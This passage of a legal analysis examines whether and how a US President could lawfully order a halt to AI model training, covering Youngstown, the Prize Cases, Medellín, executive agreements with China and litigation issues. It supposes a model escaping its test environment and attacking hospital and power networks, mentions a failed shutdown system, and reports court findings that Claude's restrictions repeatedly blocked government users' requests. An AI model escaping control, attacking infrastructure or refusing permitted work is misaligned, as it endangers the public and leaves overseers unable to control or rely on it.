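The facts favoured Truman more than they would a President halting AI training. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett said under oath that 84% of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military goods, and that the army was holding the line in Korea with ammunition instead of lives. The steel companies did not contradict him and still won. If such a direct military need could not justify seizing steel mills, it is hard to see how a looser connection to defence could justify closing a laboratory that mostly serves civilians.

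Jackson left some room for the President to act on his own powers, because he contrasted the steel dispute with a rebellion. An attack on the country launched from a data centre would be closer to a rebellion.

### Stopping an attack already under way

The leading case on sudden attack comes from the Civil War. Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of southern ports on 19 April 1861, a week after the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter, and extended it to Virginia and North Carolina on 27 April. Congress was not sitting and had not authorised a blockade. The navy began capturing ships, including the *Amy Warwick*, a brig carrying coffee that belonged to merchants in Richmond. The owners argued that Lincoln could not use war powers against them.

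The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade by five votes to four in the *Prize Cases* (1863). Justice Robert Grier accepted that a President "has no power to initiate or declare a war", but wrote that when someone else starts one, the President is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force", without waiting for Congress. He also left the President to decide whether the rebellion had become a war and how much force it called for. The dissenters thought Lincoln could not treat the conflict as a war until Congress recognised it in July 1861.

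Grier cited acts of Congress as well as Lincoln's own powers. Acts of 1795 and 1807 already let Presidents use the militia and the armed forces against invasion and insurrection. In the summer of 1861 Congress had also approved Lincoln's military measures as if it had ordered them in advance. Grier did not think this approval was necessary, but he held that it would have cured any defect. He allowed that a criminal defendant might have a better objection to approval after the fact. If Congress ratified an AI halt a month after the order, a developer prosecuted for training during that month could raise the same objection.

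The decision supports a narrow order. Suppose a model still in training breaks out of its test environment and starts shutting down hospital and power-company networks from a data centre in Texas. The developer's shutdown system fails, as OpenAI's did in September. The President orders the military's cyber-warfare command to cut the data centre's connections, and its electricity if necessary, until the attack stops. The harm has already begun, the government did not start it, the order targets its source, and Congress could not act in time.

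Even this order does not fit the case exactly, because Grier was describing a war between two sides, one of which had raised armies, held territory and declared independence. If a foreign intelligence service were directing the model, the President could say that an enemy was attacking. A model acting on nobody's instructions is not a nation or a band of rebels, so government lawyers would have to rely on the reason for Grier's rule, that the country cannot wait for Congress to vote while it is under attack. A court would probably accept that argument, and the opinions of Justices Burton and Clark in the steel case left room for the President to act in such an emergency.

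The narrow order would therefore fall in category two and have a good chance of surviving. If Congress later enacted an emergency procedure for dangerous models, the President would find it harder to justify ignoring that procedure. He could still argue that no statute may stop him from resisting an attack in the hours before the procedure can work.

A 90-day halt for the whole industry is different because it would stop training at companies whose models have attacked nobody, on the possibility that one of them might. Grier's rule covers force that has already begun, and it would help the President very little with a danger that leaves time for legislation. Lincoln called Congress into session for 4 July 1861, 80 days after his summons. The halt would last longer than that, and Congress can now assemble in a day or two.

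Government lawyers could reply that the Richmond coffee merchants had not attacked anyone either. The blockade cut off their trade because they lived in rebel territory, whatever their personal loyalties. But Grier based that result on the laws of war, which treat commerce from enemy territory as a source of the enemy's strength. No comparable rule holds one AI company responsible for another company's model.

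Some orders would fall in between. If five developers were running copies of the same compromised software and one copy had already turned hostile, the President could more easily defend a three-day halt at all five as resistance to a single attack. That defence would be weaker if the order also covered a sixth company that did not use the software, or if it lasted into a fourth week.

### The Jerusalem passport case

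A President has prevailed over Congress in category three, though on a very narrow question. In 2002 Congress passed a law allowing American citizens born in Jerusalem to have their passports list "Israel" as their place of birth. The State Department listed only "Jerusalem", because no President had acknowledged any country's sovereignty over the city. President George W. Bush signed the law but said it would interfere with his constitutional authority if it were mandatory.

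Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem that year to American parents. When the embassy in Tel Aviv refused to write "Israel" in his passport, his parents sued. Lower courts held that the dispute was a political question unsuitable for judges. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2012 and sent the case back.

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down the passport provision six to three. The government admitted that it was disobeying a statute and that the President's power was therefore at its lowest ebb. It could win only if the President alone held the power to recognise foreign governments and their territory.

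Justice Anthony Kennedy found that it did. The Constitution does not mention recognition, but it directs the President to "receive Ambassadors", and in the eighteenth century receiving a country's ambassador amounted to recognising that country. The President also negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, whereas Congress cannot open diplomatic relations by itself. Kennedy added that the country must give a single answer on recognition, because foreign governments need to know whether the United States will receive their ambassadors and whether their officials will have immunity in its courts. Presidents had been giving that answer since George Washington received the minister of revolutionary France, and Congress had mostly accepted it.

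Congress had not tried to recognise anyone's sovereignty over Jerusalem directly, but Kennedy held that it could not get the same result by making the President contradict himself in an official document. Under his opinion, Congress can still restrict trade with a country the President has recognised and refuse to fund an embassy there, and the Senate can reject his ambassador.

The government had asked for much more. It claimed "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers" for the President, quoting *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court had called him the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Kennedy wrote that the Court "declines to acknowledge that unbounded power".

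Presidents' lawyers have quoted the "sole organ" passage for decades, but the case it comes from, *Curtiss-Wright*, concerned a power Congress had granted. A congressional resolution let Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to countries at war in South America, with criminal penalties for violations, and the Court upheld that delegation. Kennedy pointed out that the broad language was unnecessary to the result, and Jackson had made much the same point in a 1952 footnote. The case supports a President who stops an AI company under a broadly worded statute about foreign threats, but it gives very little support to one acting without a statute. As Kennedy wrote, the legislature makes the law "whether the realm is foreign or domestic".

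### Whether any exclusive power covers private training

If Congress passed a law forbidding any federal official to stop a private training run without a court order, a President who defied it by claiming exclusive power over AI training would have to show that Congress had no authority to pass it.

The President would almost certainly fail to show that he alone has the power to decide whether AI training is halted. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. A large training run uses imported chips and produces something the developer sells across the country, and courts have upheld federal regulation of activities with much weaker links to interstate trade. Article II also has no clause about research or industry that could support an exclusive power, as the ambassador clause supported the President's exclusive power to recognize foreign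 governments in *Zivotofsky*.

Government lawyers would probably rely instead on Kennedy's practical reasoning that the presidency has unity and a capacity for secrecy and decisive action. A crisis involving a dangerous model might require all three, and the best evidence might be classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) observed that the Court's analysis could give the executive an advantage in later foreign affairs disputes.

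Kennedy found the power in the Constitution's text and used those qualities only to help decide that it belonged to one branch. If secrecy and speed were enough to exclude Congress, Presidents could also claim the power to declare war, which the Constitution expressly gives to Congress.

The President has some exclusive powers that bear on AI. Congress could not negotiate a pause with China in his place or take command of a military unit responding to an attack. But neither power includes a general authority to tell American companies what they may build. An order that needs such authority will fail if it falls in category three, so much depends on whether Congress has opposed the halt.

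### The President's memorandum to the Texas courts

A President might try to get around the problem by making a promise to a foreign government under his diplomatic powers and then saying that he must keep it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court considered a case in which the President had a stronger international commitment to keep than the one behind the agreement order.

The United States had ratified a treaty that entitles foreigners under arrest to ask for help from their consulates. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American officials had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners about this right. It held that the prisoners should have their convictions and sentences reconsidered, even if they had missed a state's deadline for raising the issue. In February 2005 President Bush wrote in a memorandum to his Attorney General that the United States would comply "by having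 State courts give effect to the decision".

José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for murder. The Texas courts refused to reopen his case, and the Supreme Court upheld their refusal by six votes to three.

Chief Justice Roberts began with the treaties. Everyone accepted that international law required the United States to obey the ruling. But a treaty becomes domestic law only if it is "self-executing", meaning that its terms give it that effect once the Senate approves it, or if Congress passes a statute to carry it out. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. Congress had passed no law requiring state courts to obey the ruling.

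Bush's memorandum could not make the treaties domestic law. The Senate had approved them on the understanding that they would not operate as domestic law by themselves. Roberts reasoned that a President who gave them that effect on his own was acting against that understanding, and he put the memorandum in category three. Long acquiescence by Congress could not justify it, because acquiescence matters only in category two.

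He rejected the argument from toleration anyway. Earlier Presidents had responded to the international court's rulings, but none had turned a ruling into law that overrode a state's rules. When Paraguay tried to stop an execution in Virginia in 1998, the Secretary of State only wrote to the governor to ask for a delay.

The government's other argument relied on *Dames & Moore* and similar cases, in which the Court had let Presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign countries. Roberts confined these cases to "a narrow set of circumstances" involving agreements to settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals. Presidents had made such agreements for two centuries with Congress's knowledge, but the government itself had called Bush's memorandum unprecedented.

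Roberts acknowledged that President Bush had "plainly compelling" reasons, which were to protect Americans arrested abroad and keep good relations with other countries, but he did not think they changed who makes the law. Bush could try to comply with the ruling in any other way the Constitution allowed, but he could not make it binding by himself.

### What different agreements allow

A President who wants an agreement with China to bind American developers can choose among several forms, and the form determines whether he can order them to stop training. The table assumes that no other statute already authorises the halt.

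| Form of agreement | Approval it needs | What the President may impose on US companies | Category of a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that takes effect as domestic law | Two-thirds of the Senate | The limits in the treaty's text | One, within those limits |
| Treaty that needs legislation | Two-thirds of the Senate, then a statute | Nothing until Congress passes the statute | Three before the statute, one after it |
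| Agreement approved by Congress | A statute passed by both houses | Whatever the statute authorises | One, if the statute covers the halt |
| Agreement made by the President alone | None | Nothing new, outside narrow fields such as claims settlement | Two, unless Congress has opposed the halt |

The first form would give the President the most authority from a single vote. If the Senate approved a treaty that stated expressly that no company in either country may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that the ban applies directly as law, a court could enforce it. Lawyers generally think a treaty cannot create a federal crime without a statute, so Congress would still have to act before anyone could go to prison for violating the ban.

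In treaties, countries usually prefer to promise a result and leave each government to write its own rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed the United States to cut its production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but American manufacturers had to comply because the Environmental Protection Agency regulated them under the Clean Air Act. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the treaty members' later decisions about one pesticide were not enforceable as domestic law. An AI treaty would probably need a committee to adjust its compute threshold as chips and training methods improved. Under that ruling, the committee could not lower the limit for American companies by vote alone.

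An agreement that Congress approves needs only a majority in each house, subject to the Senate's rules on debate. The United States has used this form for trade agreements and for its first agreement with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972. The President's authority under such an agreement depends partly on the wording of the approving statute. When Congress approved the current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, it provided that any term conflicting with American law would have no effect. A statute that merely welcomed an AI pause and included a similar provision would give the President much less authority than one that let the Commerce Department stop training runs.

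The President can make the last kind of agreement quickly. He can carry it out through officials who already answer to him and with any power a statute already gives him, but signing it does not give him new powers.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The sample agreement order assumes a promise that the two governments have not made. Through three rounds of talks in 2026, they published plans to discuss AI but no commitment to stop or limit its training.

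Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). But China's Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

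Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments issued statements, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. A warning from Beijing through the incident channel that a model was attacking both countries might still help a President justify a narrow defensive order, but it would not be an agreement to stop training.

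The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons was better documented. The White House put it in a statement, which Reuters quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

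Trump could keep the Shenzhen promise without a new law, because he commands the forces that would make the decisions. But the promise concerns how soldiers use AI, so it gives him no reason to stop a company in California from training a model. If he signed the agreement order today and cited the 2026 talks, a court would not need to decide what an executive agreement can do, because it would find nothing in the published record for the order to carry out.

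### Placing the agreement order

Suppose the two leaders did sign a text in which each promised to halt all training above 10^26 operations in his country for 90 days, and Trump then issued the agreement order without going to Congress.

Government lawyers would argue that the President had to halt American training to get China to halt its own, because neither country would stop its largest runs while the other continued. They would compare this with the Iranian hostage agreement in *Dames & Moore*, where the President had to end private lawsuits to get the hostages home. They could add that American developers would get something in return, since the agreement would also stop their Chinese competitors, while a purely domestic halt might cause American developers to lose their lead. If China complies and the United States can verify it, that is a better substitute for what developers give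 up than they would get from a domestic order issued without a statute.

The lawyers would also cite two older cases, *United States v. Belmont* (1937) and *United States v. Pink* (1942). When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government in 1933, it transferred to the United States its claims to certain Russian assets in New York. State courts refused to hand the assets over, but the Supreme Court made them respect the arrangement. So an agreement that a President makes alone can sometimes override state law and defeat private claims to property.

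Under *Medellín*, this argument mostly fails. Dames & Moore was suing Iran, and governments have long negotiated over what they owe each other's citizens. A developer training a model in Texas has no claim against China for the President to settle. The order implementing the agreement would instead create a new duty between the developer and its own government, which is ordinarily done by statute. The Soviet cases do not help much either, because those agreements were part of recognising a government. The United States recognised the People's Republic of China in 1979, and an agreement to pause AI training would not involve recognising a government.

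The government could fairly point out that Bush was telling state courts to reopen criminal judgments, and that the Constitution leaves criminal matters mostly to the states. A halt to AI training would not intrude on the states in that way. Roberts did stress the intrusion when he refused to extend the claims-settlement cases, but his main reason was that a President cannot make law alone. For that he relied on Justice Black's opinion in the steel-seizure case, where the President had seized private companies' mills and no state was involved.

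Courts also have a practical reason to resist the argument. If any promise to a foreign government gave the President power over Americans, he could get around Congress by finding a foreign leader willing to ask for what Congress had refused. Jackson saw the same danger in letting a President gain power at home by sending troops abroad.

Even so, an order based on the agreement would probably start in category two, although Bush's memorandum fell in category three. Roberts inferred opposition from the terms on which the Senate had approved the treaties, and the Senate would not have voted on this agreement. If the President instead got the Senate to approve a treaty that needs legislation, and then imposed the halt without waiting for that legislation, *Medellín* would put him squarely in category three. Category two would not save the order, though, because he would still need a power of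 his own to bind the companies, and the claims-settlement practice does not supply one.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 might weaken the President's position further. It bars officials from using it or any other Act to commit the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments, unless the commitment comes through a treaty or new legislation. The agreement order covers every large training run in the country, including any of the Pentagon's. If a court regarded the most capable military models as armaments, developers could argue that Congress had reserved this kind of agreement for itself. The President would answer that he was acting under the Constitution rather than any Act, and that a model is not a weapon merely because soldiers use it.

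Under *Medellín*, the President can still keep his promise by other means. He could stop federal training where the law allows and ask the companies that signed the September safety accord to pause. Neither step would guarantee China that every large American training run had stopped. A careful negotiator would therefore promise to seek legislation and have both countries' halts begin on the day Congress passed it.

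## How a halt order would be tested in court

A court will decide which Jackson category a halt order belongs in only if someone with standing sues and the dispute is still live when the judges reach it. A challenge to a 90-day halt could fail on either point.

### Who can sue, and whom

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A developer with a training run in progress that would use more than 10^26 operations would have standing as soon as the order took effect. A developer that had only planned such a run would need evidence of the plan, such as a contract for the chips. A cloud company that lost the developer's business could probably sue too.

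The company with the strongest case against a halt order may not want to sue. Anthropic did not sue over the June export order. When one of its customers sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A developer that sells to the government and expects to negotiate its next release with the same officials has good reasons to comply rather than sue.

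The defendant should be an official, not the President. Courts are very reluctant to issue orders against a President, but they can forbid his subordinates to carry out an unlawful instruction, which is why the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit shows that this approach still works. On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic sued the agencies in San Francisco, and the government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against a President. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Youngstown* in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and replied that Trump was not a party and that the relief would only stop agencies from acting.

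If the order rested on no statute, a developer might have no obvious defendant to sue, because disobeying the order would carry no penalty. If the developer kept training, the government would have to ask a judge to order it to stop, and the court would face the same constitutional question with the government as plaintiff.

### Why the form of the order matters

A developer's most useful claim is usually one under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* that the Act does not cover the President. An agency's part in a decision can also escape review, as it did in that case. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census and challenged the Commerce Secretary's report to the President. The Court held that the report was not final agency action,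 because the President could still have changed the figures before sending them to Congress.

So it matters who orders the halt. If the Commerce Department only recommends a halt and the President orders it, the developer may have no agency action to challenge. If the Department issues a rule or letter, the developer can challenge that. Of the six sample orders, the export order is most clearly an agency action, but Congress has exempted such orders from most APA review.

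Jurisdiction complicates a challenge to the federal-resources order. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that suits to restore terminated grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can seldom order an agency to resume funding.

### How *Dalton* could keep *Youngstown* out of the case

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a President who goes beyond a statute does not violate the Constitution for that reason alone. The case concerned a plan to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. A commission had recommended a list of closures under a 1990 statute, and the President had to accept or reject the list as a whole. Senator Arlen Specter and others argued that officials had broken the statute's procedures, so the President had no power to approve the list and had violated the separation of powers by doing so.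 The Court rejected that constitutional claim and also held that courts could not review how the President used the discretion this statute gave him.

Suppose the President signs the IEEPA order himself, and a developer argues that its purely domestic training run involves no foreign interest. A government lawyer could answer that the President invoked IEEPA, so any dispute about its limits is statutory. The APA does not allow claims against the President, so the developer would be left with "ultra vires" review, in which a court intervenes only if the order plainly violates a clear statutory limit. The Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). On this argument, the judge would not reach Jackson's categories.

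The Court distinguished *Youngstown* in *Dalton* because Truman's lawyers had conceded "the absence of any statutory authority", as Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, explains. That reasoning would reward a President for citing some statute, however badly it fits.

Challengers can reply that the base-closure law left the choice to the President, whereas Congress limited IEEPA to property with a foreign interest. Critics in Notice & Comment add that the Court stopped well short of holding that presidential acts without statutory authority can never violate the Constitution. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in a brief that courts have long recognised an implied right to seek injunctions against constitutional violations, and that this right applies when a President encroaches on Congress's lawmaking power.

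The best reply is to ask the government what authority supports the halt if the statute does not cover it. If its lawyers fall back on the President's own powers, they have raised a constitutional question, and *Youngstown* governs it. If they disclaim any such power, as they did in the tariff case, the order is lawful only if the statute authorizes it. The government would still want to argue that *Dalton* prevents the court from reading the statute closely, but the importers who challenged the tariffs won in 2026 on that kind of reading.

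#### *Dalton* since 2025

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has given the government the most help. In *Global Health Council v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), groups that received foreign aid money argued that Trump had violated the separation of powers by refusing to spend what Congress had appropriated. A divided panel held that *Dalton* barred the claim. When the full D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to rehear the case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the claim depended on whether the appropriations were mandatory, "which makes it statutory for reviewability purposes". But the panel softened its opinion in an order of 28 August 2025, deleting a passage that said the Impoundment Control Act ruled out an APA claim.

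Another panel read *Dalton* in much the same way in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, where employees challenged the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting rehearing, called this a misreading. The D.C. Circuit (2025) vacated the panel's judgment and scheduled reargument before all its judges for 24 February 2026. The government has made the same argument in a dispute over a cancelled grant programme, so lawyers defending a halt order would certainly try it.

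Lin's decision of August 2026 is the closest case to a halt order, because it concerned a presidential directive about an AI company. She cited *Youngstown* and *Dalton* together and rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim. She found that the company had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority". But Anthropic won on its free speech, due process and APA claims. Section 558, one of the provisions that helped it, forbids agencies to issue orders or impose sanctions except "as authorized by law".

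A developer challenging a halt should plead both a *Youngstown* claim and a Section 558 claim. Its *Youngstown* claim would be stronger than Anthropic's, because a President has some inherent authority over which software his own agencies use, but no one has identified any such authority over private research. The Section 558 claim would still be safer, because the section forbids the Commerce Department from ordering a halt without statutory authority.

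### Interim relief, and who must obey meanwhile

Until a judge intervenes, the developer has to decide whether to comply. It could keep training and argue, if prosecuted, that the order was invalid, but few executives would risk that when violating IEEPA can carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years. An injunction changes who bears the risk. Officials must obey if a court forbids them to enforce the halt, while a developer must obey an injunction the government obtains against it, even if a higher court later finds that the judge was wrong.

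To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment can repair, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest favour it. The government argued in 1952 that the steel companies could sue for compensation instead. Black disagreed, because the companies might not recover anything for an unlawful taking and because the damage to a going business is hard to measure. The damage from losing three months of AI research would be even harder to measure. The government would answer that a developer can save a copy of a half-trained model and resume from it, and that a halt binding every American competitor would not make any of them fall behind the others.

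Judges may accept that a government action will cause irreparable harm and still refuse to suspend it. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth also excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law, and Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. The court refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict (order quoted by MeriTalk). An industry-wide halt would cost far more, but the government would also describe a far greater danger.

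#### Deference to security findings

Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's case against Anthropic within a month of each other, under different statutes, and disagreed about how much to trust it. Judge Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that its reasons rested on a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and that officials had since backed away from the memorandum's main claim. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

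In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September, Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute during an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

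A court is more likely to defer to the President if the evidence of danger was written down before he signed the halt order. But that deference covers only facts and predictions. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a regulatory statute means, so a judge could accept the evidence that a model is dangerous and still hold that the power to "allocate" does not include the power to forbid training.

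#### Relief for one developer or for all

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions. An injunction can give the plaintiffs complete relief but cannot go further to protect everyone else. If OpenAI alone sued over the DPA order and won, it could resume training while Google and Anthropic still could not.

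That would be an odd result for a safety measure, and it would push every other developer to sue within days. Few companies train models this large, so they could easily join one case. They may be too few for a class action, which groups in the birthright litigation turned to after *CASA*. The Court also left open whether the APA lets judges vacate an agency's action for everybody, which is another reason for developers to prefer an agency defendant. But vacatur may not be enough. Lin added an injunction in Anthropic's case partly because vacating the Pentagon's decisions would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out Trump's directive.

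### Fifty-five days in 1952

The steel companies asked for a temporary restraining order the day after the seizure, and Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused it. Judge David Pine heard the case in late April, ruled against the government on every point, and issued an injunction on 30 April. The appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, by five votes to four. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The Justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June, 55 days after Truman's broadcast.

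Sawyer therefore kept the mills for nearly the whole 55 days despite losing in the trial court. But when the Supreme Court extended the stay, it barred him from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. This stopped the government from using the delay to settle the dispute that had led to the seizure.

Recent cases about AI companies have moved at very different speeds.

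| Order | First significant interim result | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | Day 22: injunction, suspended the same day | Day 55: Supreme Court ruling |
| Trump's directive on Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | Day 27: preliminary injunction | Day 181: trial court's final ruling on the merits |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 3 March 2026 | Day 36: request to suspend it refused | Day 206: appeals court ruling |
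| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | None | Day 18: controls lifted |

Lin issued the preliminary injunction in the February case on 26 March, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), but delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal. After refusing to suspend the exclusion, the D.C. Circuit took more than five months to rule, although it had promised to move quickly.

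Anthropic obeyed the export order within hours and negotiated. DW reported that the controls ended after the company agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for future models. Steptoe, a law firm, adds that the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the new safety filter. The government obtained these lasting promises without a judge examining whether the order was legal.

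### Legion LegalTech and the problem of mootness

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, did sue. It relied on Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It argued that the order exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

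Legion's Canadian programmers made it a better plaintiff than most customers. The order allowed all-American firms to use the models, so such a firm would have had to explain why it was suing the government when Anthropic had switched them off. It could have argued that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order, an argument courts often accept. The APA claim was harder because of ECRA's exemption from the APA. Legion would have needed to persuade the judge that the letter went so far beyond ECRA that the exemption did not cover it.

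Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and no ruling on Legion's claims has been reported. Once the models were available again, there was nothing left for a court to enjoin. A court must normally dismiss a case as moot when it can no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief.

Legion could point to the exception to mootness for defendants who stop voluntarily. The exception keeps the government from dropping a policy whenever it is about to lose and reviving it later, and Lutnick's letter reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Lin applied the exception in August, noting that the government still defended its actions and would not agree to an order against repeating them. Judges vary in how readily they apply it. In June, after the Justice Department dropped its planned "Anti-Weaponization Fund", a judge in Washington held a challenge to the fund moot, as NTD's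 *Judge Says Challenge to 'Anti-Weaponization Fund' Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* reported. In September, a judge in Virginia hearing a parallel case worried that the fund could return in another form.

An order that expires raises a slightly different problem, because the government hasn't changed course to avoid a ruling. In March 2017 Trump suspended entry from six mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. Lower courts blocked the suspension, and in June the Supreme Court revived part of it and scheduled argument for October. After the suspension expired on 24 September, the Court declared the dispute moot and vacated a lower-court judgment against the government. A developer that beat a 90-day halt in the trial court could lose its precedent the same way.

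The developer's best answer to a claim of mootness would be the exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short for full litigation, so a 90-day halt would easily qualify. The developer would also need to show a reasonable expectation that it would face another halt, and if the President had called the danger permanent, that would be evidence. A claim for compensation, or a prosecution for training during the halt, would not become moot when the order expired.

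### A 90-day halt, day by day

If the Commerce Department put the DPA order into effect on a Monday and a developer sued that week, a judge could rule on a restraining order within days. If the case moved at the pace of Anthropic's suit in San Francisco, a preliminary injunction would come in about the fourth week and take effect in the fifth. The government would ask the appeals court for a stay and, if it lost, the Supreme Court. Those applications could easily take the case past day 50. A final ruling before day 90 would require the Supreme Court to act as quickly as it did in 1952, and even then the ruling would spare the developer only the last 35 days of the halt.

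So the decision on a stay may have more practical effect than the final judgment. If a higher court stays the injunction, the halt runs its full length, even if the Justices later put the order in category three. If no court stays it, the developer restarts its training run and may finish before the appeal is decided. A government win on appeal would then do little to prevent the danger, if the government was right about it.

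A judge uneasy with both outcomes could attach conditions, as the 1952 stay did. For instance, the judge might let the developer resume training on machines with no outside connection if it promised not to release or use the model until the appeal ended. That would protect the public better than an ordinary injunction and burden the developer less than a stay, but it would help only if the government feared what the finished model might do. If officials feared that the model could escape during training, they would oppose any restart.

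If the President renewed the halt on day 90, the case would no longer be at risk of becoming moot, and the courts would have time for a full decision. He would also have to explain why, after three months, he had still not obtained a statute.
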